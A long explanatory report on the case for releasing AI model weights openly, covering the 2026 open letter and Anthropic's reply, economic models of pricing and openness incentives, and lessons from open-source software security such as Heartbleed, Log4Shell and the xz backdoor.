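# Arguments for releasing AI model weights openly, and the evidence for them

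## What open weights are and what is claimed for them

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer or its chosen partners control, and customers use them as a service. Supporters of open release credit it with lower prices, faster innovation, better science and more privacy, and some also think it makes AI safer. Critics answer that a developer who publishes weights can no longer control how people use them.

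A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers used in those calculations. During training, a computer runs the model on huge quantities of text, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Anyone with the architecture, the finished weights and enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's help. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

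Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it only through an app, or sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's machines. It can also let customers fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further on their own data without receiving the weights. At the next level, users can download the weights. At the two most open levels, the developer also releases the training data and code, one with restrictions on use and one without.

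### What a download gives, and what it lacks

An API customer sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who holds the weights can also record the model's internal activity as it runs and alter that activity to see what changes, which researchers call white-box access. This access is more limited than the term implies, because nobody can read a trillion numbers line by line as a programmer reads source code. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, raises this point against easy comparisons with open-source software.

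Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model by any method, compress it, remove parts of it or merge it with another model, and can share the result where the licence allows. Hosted fine-tuning allows some of these changes, on the provider's terms. The downloader can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, which keeps sensitive data on site. The downloaded copy also stays fixed, so a researcher can use the same model in five years, whereas a provider can alter or retire a hosted model at any time.

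The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open source AI" for models that come with their training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, so weights alone do not qualify. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of research that required the data and code as well as the weights. Researchers working with Olmo, a fully open language model from the institute Ai2, injected new information into the training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it.

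Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how far an open-weight model can be from something anyone can study and run. Nvidia lists the size of the model's training data and how it was collected as undisclosed. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is released under Moonshot's own licence. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token (the unit of text in which models read and write), because it selects 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks each time, but the machine running it has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. At roughly four bits per parameter, they take up about 1.4 terabytes before overheads. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes and reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models.

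Few people own 64 accelerators, so most users of a model this size will access it through the API of an inference provider, a company that hosts models and sells their output. They can choose and switch hosts, which a closed model may not allow, but they still send their data to a third party. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop. How much of the case for openness applies to a user therefore depends heavily on whether they need a large model or a small one.

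Whatever a model's size, releasing its weights is irreversible because nobody can recall them once other people have copied them, whereas a developer can open a closed model later. People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.

### The case as its supporters make it

The fullest recent statement of the case for open weights is an open letter on American policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, at a time when the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, the French developer Mistral,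 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

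The signatories start from open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and make these claims for open weights:

- Startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own, and without paying frontier prices for routine tasks.
- Competition increases among model developers and also among those who sell chips, cloud services and applications, and costs fall.
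- Customers control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid vendor lock-in, the dependence on one supplier that arises when switching is costly.
- Defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use.
- Outsiders can test open models, find their flaws and build safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure.
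- The United States will lead by spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, more than by owning the single best model.

They concede "real and distinct risks": the developer loses control of the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace. They think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and hold off on "premature restrictions". They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from unlawful extraction. The letter contains no figures and cites no studies, so its claims are best read as hypotheses.

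Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a post that Anthropic published. He denies ever seeking a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He rejects the claims about safeguards and defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions case by case.

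The two camps are therefore closer than the dispute over signatures implies. They agree about the direction of openness's effect on access, competition and control, and can differ only about its size, but they disagree about whether openness helps with safeguards and defence at all.

### Who gains from openness and who from restriction

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money or work at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, and it profits when many organisations train and host their own models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that Nvidia has a defensive motive, because in a market of many middling customers, none is strong enough to design its own chips. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's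 IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can afford to offer such models cheaply because chips are its main business.

Cloud companies make money from hosting whichever model a customer chooses. 吕 interprets Microsoft's signature as a hedge, since the company holds a large stake in OpenAI and would rather not depend on one closed supplier. In 吕's view, Meta gives models away to reduce what its rivals can charge. Hugging Face runs the platform where people share the files. Venture investors need cheap models because few of the startups they fund could afford to train one. The length of the first list also makes support look slightly broader than it is. One signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobby group whose founding was led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, as Huxiu points out, and both of them signed too.

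Closed laboratories stand to gain from restrictions on open weights. If customers cannot legally switch to a cheap downloadable model, they keep paying API prices, which support the laboratories' valuations. One chief executive told Axios for *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of business customers moving to cheaper models was "existential". Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his aim.

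Commercial interest does not predict very well who signed, though. Google and OpenAI signed even though they still depend on the closed-model business, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Artzi suspects that some companies signed because their public relations departments advised it. He discloses that he is a Cornell professor whose research depends on open models and that he also works for Google DeepMind.

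### Two lists of benefits

Two longer documents sort the benefits with more care than the letter does. One is the Safety Report of February 2026. The other dates from November 2026 and comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. There Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the benefits into four categories:

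| Category in the framework | What it includes | Counterpart in the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight | Independent audits, more evaluators, realistic simulated attacks | More people test models, which makes finding flaws likelier but not certain |
| AI research | Work on models' internals, replication, cumulative progress | Researchers with few resources can replicate and extend existing systems |
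| Adoption and innovation | Cyber defence, cheaper development, privacy and offline use, neglected languages | Fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes; control of sensitive data |
| Diffusion of power | Less market concentration, access for developing regions, decentralised governance | Access for low-resource regions |

The large overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the framework cites the Safety Report as a source for five of its thirteen specific benefits. The differences are more informative, as Bengio and colleagues do not list market competition, decentralised governance or cyber defence among the benefits of open weights. These three are also the most political items, and the July letter relies heavily on two of them.

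Tse and colleagues also omit a condition when they cite the Safety Report for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Bengio and colleagues limit that view to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even for those models they say the balance depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. The omission matters because Tse and colleagues' framework deals with models at or near the frontier.

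### The comparison with hosted and limited access

A benefit counts in favor of open weights only if a closed service, or limited access for approved users, would not have supplied it. A list of good things people do with open models does not show this by itself. Risk analysts make the same kind of comparison when they speak of marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

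Open weights offer some benefits that a hosted service cannot. Users can run the model without a connection and keep a copy that the provider cannot alter. For other uses, the advantage is less clear. A company that wants a model for drafting contracts may do just as well by fine-tuning a hosted one, and the closed service will often be more capable, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months.

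Limited access is the stronger alternative to open release, because it can include the weights. Tse and colleagues judge that staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads for approved users keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. Z.ai took this route with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An auditor who can look inside a model under such an arrangement does not need it to be public. But the developer has to know about people and agree to admit them. A famous university laboratory will probably get in, but a student without connections or a critic whose findings could embarrass the company may not.

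The effect of open weights on prices is even harder to judge, because the proper comparison is with a market that has no open models, which nobody can observe directly. A closed model may be cheap because its seller fears a free competitor, so its low price doesn't show that open weights contributed nothing.

Defenders of a particular release sometimes argue that it adds little risk because similar models are already available. If so, the rule implies that it also adds little benefit of the kinds those models already provide, so estimates of added risk and added benefit should rise or fall together.

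Each argument calls for its own kind of evidence and has its own rival to beat:

| Argument for open weights | Evidence that tests it | Alternative it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices, more competition | Economic models; records of prices and use | Cheap models from closed developers |
| Faster innovation, wider participation | History of open-source software; records of downloads and derivative models | API access and hosted fine-tuning |
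| Better science | Publications and replications | White-box access for approved researchers |
| Adaptation to other languages and values | Fine-tuning experiments | Hosted fine-tuning |
| More flaws found and fixed | Experiments on released weights | Vetted outside auditors |
| Privacy and control of data | Surveys and court cases | Contracts that limit what a provider stores |
| Freedom from one supplier | Cases of models withdrawn or changed | Several competing closed suppliers |
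| Stronger defence | Security incidents | Special access for vetted defenders |
| Greater safety overall | Measurements of how fast capabilities spread | Closed or staged release with safeguards |

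## Economic models of giving weights away

In theory, open weights lower prices by increasing competition. A developer that keeps its weights private decides who may sell its model, so it can charge well above the cost of running it. Once the weights are public, any inference provider can host the same model without having paid to train it. Hosts that charge much more than their costs lose customers to those that charge less, so the price tends towards the cost of computing. Open models also limit what developers of closed models can charge, because customers will pay no more than the open model's price plus whatever the closed model's extra quality and avoiding the trouble of switching are worth to them.

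How low the price ceiling is depends on the hosts. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the analyst Ben Thompson describes three suppliers of an identical good, each able to make 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, all three sell at $20, and only the supplier with the highest costs makes no profit. The price therefore follows the cost of the most expensive host whose output the market still needs. When chips are scarce, the price can stay even higher, because publishing weights doesn't add servers. Thompson thinks this was the case in July 2026, and he doubts that Chinese open models cost less to run than American closed ones.

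He also points out that customers pay for finished tasks, and models differ in how many tokens a task takes. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at release, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3 needs twice as many tokens for a task, its output costs the customer the same.

The argument also depends on the licence, because hosts must be free to compete. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Moonshot put K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor's, and that Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest open model, Qwen3.8-Max. A developer that publishes weights but limits who may sell access to them keeps some control over the price.

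### Why small users still buy hosted access

Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour and produces 40 million tokens an hour at full use. A million tokens then cost $0.50, but they cost $5 if the server runs at one-tenth use and produces only 4 million tokens an hour.

An inference provider pools customers who are busy at different times. If this keeps a server half occupied, the provider's cost is $1 per million tokens, and it might charge $1.25. A small firm that needs 10 million tokens a day would then pay $12.50 a day for hosted access, compared with $480 to rent the server all day. Renting it for one hour and running the day's work in one batch would still cost $20, and the work would have to wait for that hour. Self-hosting becomes cheaper only above 16 million tokens an hour around the clock, before paying anyone to maintain the server.

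So small users save money on large models mostly because hosts compete, and hardly at all by downloading the weights. A small firm that runs a large model on its own server is usually paying extra for a benefit such as privacy. This doesn't apply to models small enough to run on a laptop.

### A model of lock-in and the "openness trap"

The analysis so far takes the release as given. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues ask how open a developer would choose to be. Their economic model has an established developer, a rival that arrives later, a deployer that builds an application on one of the two developers' AI models, and the application's users.

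In the first period, the established developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make the model's weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and a better-adapted model gets more use. In the second period, the rival offers its own model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays with the established developer or switches.

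Openness helps the developer at first and can hurt it later. Adaptation in the first period costs cQ²/(1 + η), where Q is effort, η is openness and c is a constant, so greater openness brings more effort and more fee income. But the published material also divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. The deployer, however, learns to get the best from the developer's model by using it, which divides the later cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures the strength of this learning. The deployer stays if kQ is at least as large as η.

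The developer ends up with one of three strategies. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1 and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
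| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

When learning is weak, a developer has little hope of keeping the customer, so it opens everything and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts the fee to increase use and can then be fairly open again.

The openness trap arises when a law demands full openness from a developer that would otherwise choose Dominate. The developer would have charged a low fee only because it expected to keep the deployer. Under the law it will lose the deployer, so it raises the fee. At k = 0.26, openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, while the fee increases fivefold and first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The rival's model becomes easier to adapt in the second period, but total welfare still drops by about 3%.

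In this example, however, the trap appears only when k is above roughly 0.257, which is about the top 4% of the range the model covers. At lower values of k, the law leaves welfare unchanged or raises it. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear when the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

A more serious reservation is that Xu and colleagues assume the developer controls the price of access even after opening everything. If the weights were downloadable under a permissive licence, other hosts would undercut the high fee that the trap depends on. The result therefore applies better to compulsory documentation, or to weights under a restrictive licence, than to weights that anyone may host.

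The paper's analysis of subsidies is relevant to the July letter, which asks the government to give startups more computing power. A subsidy for each unit of model use can shift a developer from Dominate to Defend. The developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open, which leaves the deployer worse off. Free computing power differs from a per-use subsidy, as the paper acknowledges, but it too could prompt developers to change their terms.

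### Other models, other answers

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws, such as the EU's AI Act, that exempt "open-source" models from some duties. In its setup, a regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify and sets the penalty for models that do not qualify. A developer with a finished model chooses how open to make it, and a specialist firm then improves it for a particular field. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper but shifts hosting costs onto the specialist. By being more open, the developer gives up part of its revenue share and gains some reputation.

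Without regulation, the developer tends to close its model as the starting quality rises, because a good model sells without a specialist's help. It makes weak models partly open because otherwise nobody would adopt them. The authors see the same pattern in the market, where the best closed models have stayed some months ahead of the best open ones. This gap fits their theory, but it would also appear if closed developers had more money to spend on training.

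The effect of regulation also depends on the model's quality. A suitable rule can leave both firms better off if the model is weak. For a strong model, regulation can only shift income from the developer to the specialist, though the specialist then improves the model further. If the penalty is too small for the openness demanded, the developer pays it and stays closed, and both firms lose. The developer complies only if the penalty exceeds the net cost of compliance, which is the lost revenue and the expense of release minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. This cost rises with the model's quality, so a fixed penalty has the least effect on the best models. The analysis covers a single developer without competitors and leaves out safety risks.

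In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), whether a firm chooses open release depends on the share of compatible applications it owns. Open release trades immediate income from the firm's API for faster technical progress with outside help. Firms with few applications prefer the income, while firms that dominate the applications have such large resources of their own that outside contributions hardly matter to them. Firms between these extremes are the most likely to release.

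Results in this literature depend on how the modeller sets up the problem. According to Qiu and colleagues, an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' paper treated openness as imposed from outside and found that a moderate amount could leave everyone worse off than none. In the current version, the developer chooses how open to be, and the conclusions are different.

Moonshot doesn't fit either of the other theories well. It is a young company that sells subscriptions and API access, and K3 was close to the frontier, yet it published the weights. The likely explanation is a shortage of computing capacity, which neither theory centres on. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, reports that demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's servers within three days and forced it to stop taking subscriptions. A firm that cannot serve its customers loses little when other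 companies serve them, and it gains users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that open weights "unlock" computing capacity that other companies have paid for.

### Why firms release weights, and when they stop

RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Most firms that do give models away sell what economists call a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when models are cheap. Nvidia sells chips, Alibaba sells cloud services, and IBM sells consulting and software. A Letter a Day, an investment newsletter, argues that Nvidia has a further motive, because money that closed laboratories keep as profit isn't spent on chips. Thompson applies the same logic to China as a whole, since cheap AI would benefit its strong robotics and manufacturing industries.

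Other firms release weights to gain users. Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) attributes the original Chinese releases to the laboratories' practical need for adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Lambert, who formerly built open models at Ai2, thinks most of these laboratories would rather build the best model than be open for its own sake.

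The economic motives for releasing weights weaken under different conditions. A chip maker has a motive as long as open models increase demand for its chips. A cloud company has less of one if competitors host the same weights more cheaply. A developer that releases weights to attract users has less reason to do so once it has those users and enough servers to sell them access. A laboratory that released weights while catching up with competitors has more to lose by releasing them once it has caught up.

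Meta and Alibaba were both known for open models, and both launched a closed flagship in 2026. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April with no weights and no technical paper (AI Central, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*). But in August it announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence that runs on a single consumer graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

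Alibaba did nearly the reverse. It had usually sold its largest models only through its cloud, and Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first of its Max models with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Thompson suspected that Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source had prompted that release. If so, the effect was brief, since Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November with closed weights, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* adds that Alibaba promised to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in turn.

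Alibaba's choice fits the theory that firms sell their best model and give away lesser ones. Meta's fits only if one counts the six months when Muse Spark was available solely on Meta's terms. Both firms changed direction within months while their main businesses stayed the same, so advertising or cloud income alone cannot explain when they release weights. Customers who build on either firm's models can keep the published weights, but later models may not be open.

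### The objection from investment

If free models lower prices, they also lower the reward for building better ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made this argument the day after K3's debut, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to a summary in cloudmagazin (2026), he thinks open models spread existing AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the frontier, because investors will not spend billions on a lead that will soon be lost to a free model.

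A hypothetical developer spends $3 billion on a training run and earns $500 million a month above running costs until someone matches its model. It needs six months to recover the money. If an equally good free model arrives after four months and wipes out the margin, the developer is $1 billion short. A developer that foresees this may not train the model at all. Investors have at times taken this danger seriously. RedMonk recalls that Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value a month after DeepSeek published a strong model in December 2024.

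Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that free substitutes are harmless if customers still want to pay for the frontier, and that if customers switch, the frontier was not worth its price. He adds that free software has not stopped companies from investing around it. The first argument does not always hold, because a customer choosing between two finished models has no reason to consider what the paid one cost to develop, and may switch even when the research was worth funding. The problem is worse if the free model learned from the paid model's outputs. In that case, Stout says, closed developers should guard their APIs better.

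Thompson replies that he expects revenue from running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them, so laboratories can prosper on lower margins and larger volumes. The leaders also have months to cut their running costs before others catch up. They learn from how customers use their models, and they sell products, such as coding tools, that people are slow to abandon. In the example above, some of the $500 million a month would then continue after the free model arrived. A short lead may also push a developer to start its next model sooner. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues can settle which effect is larger, because both take the quality of the original model as given and leave out the decision to invest in it.

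A variant of the objection is that Chinese releases are dumping, the sale of goods below cost to ruin foreign competitors. Stout doubts this because a company that dumps goods has to raise prices later to recover its losses, which is hard to do with a model that everyone has already downloaded. This argument rules out a laboratory profiting from dumping by itself, but it is less convincing for a state that expects to recover the money elsewhere, for instance from robot sales.

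Lambert agrees with Ball that open models cut the laboratories' profits, make it harder for them to raise money and delay the most powerful systems, though he does not expect this to topple OpenAI or Anthropic. He welcomes the delay because it gives society more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring and leaves less power with a few companies.

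## Open-source software as a precedent

Open-source software comes with its source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. When it spread in the 1990s, established vendors expected free substitutes to wipe out their profits, a fear similar to Ball's for AI laboratories. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that free software moved profits around the software industry and did not destroy them. He uses this history to predict what open weights will do to the AI industry.

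### Where the profits went

Many customers had no use for source code and kept paying for a working system with support and training. Vendors of closed software moved into managed databases, security and consulting. Cheap components also enlarged the market, because free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which needed databases and cloud computing that companies could charge for. Large firms eventually built businesses on free software. Microsoft had been openly hostile to Linux, the free operating system, but came to support it on its own cloud. Oracle acquired the developer of MySQL, a free alternative to its main product.

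Taboga notes that free software hurt firms whose core product it replaced. Sellers of proprietary Unix systems, for example, lost much of their market to Linux on cheap servers. The people who wrote the software also didn't always share in the gains. Amazon built a large business around database engines it did not own. MongoDB in 2018 and Elastic in 2021 adopted licences that made it harder for cloud companies to sell their software as a service. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 probably serves a similar purpose.

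Taboga also concludes that free competition pushed closed vendors to innovate. His argument is historical, gives no figures on investment, and answers only part of Ball's objection. Programmers could write Linux piece by piece, many of them unpaid at first, whereas a frontier model needs a huge investment before it has any users. Taboga warns that open weights are corporate products, published for strategic reasons, and "not a volunteer commons". The precedent gives good reason to expect profits to move towards hosting, integration and support, but little evidence about who will pay for future training runs.

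### The $8.8 trillion estimate

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what open-source software is worth. It uses the size of widely used packages to estimate the labour needed to rewrite them, and prices that labour at market wages. Rewriting every package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, which is the paper's estimate of the software's value to users.

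A package that costs $100,000 to write and has 5,000 corporate users thus adds $100,000 to the first total and $500 million to the second. The second total is about 2,100 times the first, and that ratio is in effect the average number of firms using each package, weighted by the cost of writing it.

Estimates of the economic value of open-source software are sensitive to the inputs. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects to the choice of programming languages, the outsized effect of Go (one of those languages), and the lack of public data. He also points out that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source projects, sponsored the research.

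A larger problem is that the $8.8 trillion estimate assumes that, without free packages, each firm would have written its own replacements rather than buying them. But some vendor would have written a package once and sold it to many firms, and other firms would have done without. The gain from open over closed software must therefore be smaller than $8.8 trillion, and measuring it would require knowing what closed vendors would have charged.

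The same calculation gives absurd results for AI. If a model cost $500 million to train and 10,000 firms used it, its value to users would be $5 trillion, although hardly any of those firms would have trained a frontier model. More usefully, the paper found that 5% of open-source developers created 96% of the value to users (abstract quoted in Willison 2024), so free software with a vast number of users depends on rather few people.

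### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

The many-eyes argument holds that public inspection finds and fixes flaws faster than private inspection. It goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond, whose 1998 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* popularized the idea that with enough people looking, every bug is shallow, meaning that someone will find it easy to spot or fix. The obvious objection is that attackers can inspect the code too.

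Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under certain conditions, the help that open code gives attackers and the help it gives defenders cancel out. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* explains his argument, which starts from the fact that testers find the easiest flaws first. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that another hour exposes a flaw is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This slows both attackers and testers, so *t* hours of testing now achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with the code. The testers leave more flaws behind, which offsets the attackers' slowdown, and the attackers' chance of finding a flaw in an hour is again roughly *K*/*t*.

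With *K* = 1, λ = 4 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw if the code is open. If it is closed, the testing is worth only 2,500 hours. Someone with the code would then need 2,500 hours to find a flaw, but an attacker without it takes four times as long, which is again 10,000 hours. If code that outsiders have tested without seeing it suddenly leaks or becomes public, attackers need only the 2,500 hours. They benefit at once, while defenders need time to catch up.

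The theorem assumes that a system has many independent flaws, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson is mainly interested in how real systems depart from these assumptions. Attackers have the advantage when each flaw is hard to find. If a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who has tested for a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of having found that particular flaw. Related flaws can also make a system brittle. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs were obscure for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more.

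Other factors may favour open code. Programmers may take more care when they know that others will read their work, and users of open software may report faults better. Anderson observes that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to expose its faults. He infers that better code or more effective testing compensated for Linux's smaller number of users.

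In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. An army gains little by publishing its defences, because it can give orders to its own side in private and an enemy may get only one chance to attack. Attackers can probe mass-market software easily and repeatedly until they learn its secrets anyway. Its defenders are scattered, and nobody can warn them all without also informing the attackers. Disclosure is more likely to help for such software, provided that it leads to better defences and that these reach other users.

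### How long flaws survive in public code

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether a carefully maintained open system becomes safer with age. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Finding half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years, a minimum because others may still have been undiscovered.

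Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. This suggests that fewer were left to find, although fewer people may have been looking. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier examined other systems and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both, but newly written code was not clearly safer than older code had been when it was new.

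Inspection is still slow. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open projects and estimated that they lasted about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the browser project that Google leads, and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library that had very little money for most of its history. Resources are a plausible reason for the gap, but the study also found that flaws last longer in projects with older code. All these studies predate the AI tools that now find flaws in large numbers.

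*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared open and closed code across 17 packages, including browsers, web servers and databases. In half of the comparisons, published vulnerabilities appeared at shorter intervals in the open software, and in the others there was no difference. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly. Shorter intervals could mean that open software has more flaws or that people find more of them, and a closed vendor can fix a flaw without telling anyone. The evidence on what happens after discovery is less favourable to openness. LinuxInsider reports a study by Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, which found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source software sooner and made more attempts. A public fix shows attackers where unpatched systems are weak.

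### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a missing check in OpenSSL, which much of the web used to encrypt traffic. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server then returned up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw two years later. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. After the disclosure, large technology companies began to fund it. Google and the OpenBSD team also each produced a cleaned-up version, which they could do because the code was public.

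Log4Shell, a vulnerability reported in 2021, came from a feature that developers had deliberately added to Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. Log4j followed certain instructions when they appeared in the text it was recording, so an attacker could type one into a chat box or login form and make the server download and run hostile code. The feature's code had been public for eight years before a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported the danger. The volunteers who maintained Log4j released a first fix within weeks, but it was incomplete and they had to issue several more. Many companies struggled to find out which of their products contained the library.

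In the xz case, the attacker took advantage of openness. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years to xz, a compression tool with a single overworked maintainer, and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 this person released a version with a hidden backdoor into Linux servers. The malicious code was in test files that were not human-readable, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the release.

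Public code helped people diagnose and repair these flaws quickly once someone had noticed them, but it did not prevent any of them. In Freund's case, access to the code let someone outside the project find the cause. The weak point each time was a lack of paid, organised review, which publishing the code did not provide.

### From code to weights

Open weights share some of these features, but people cannot work on them in the same way.

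| | Open-source software | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Programmers can read the code and trace a fault to a line | Researchers have to run the model and experiment |
| Cost of contributing | A laptop and some time | Little for a small model; many accelerators for a large one |
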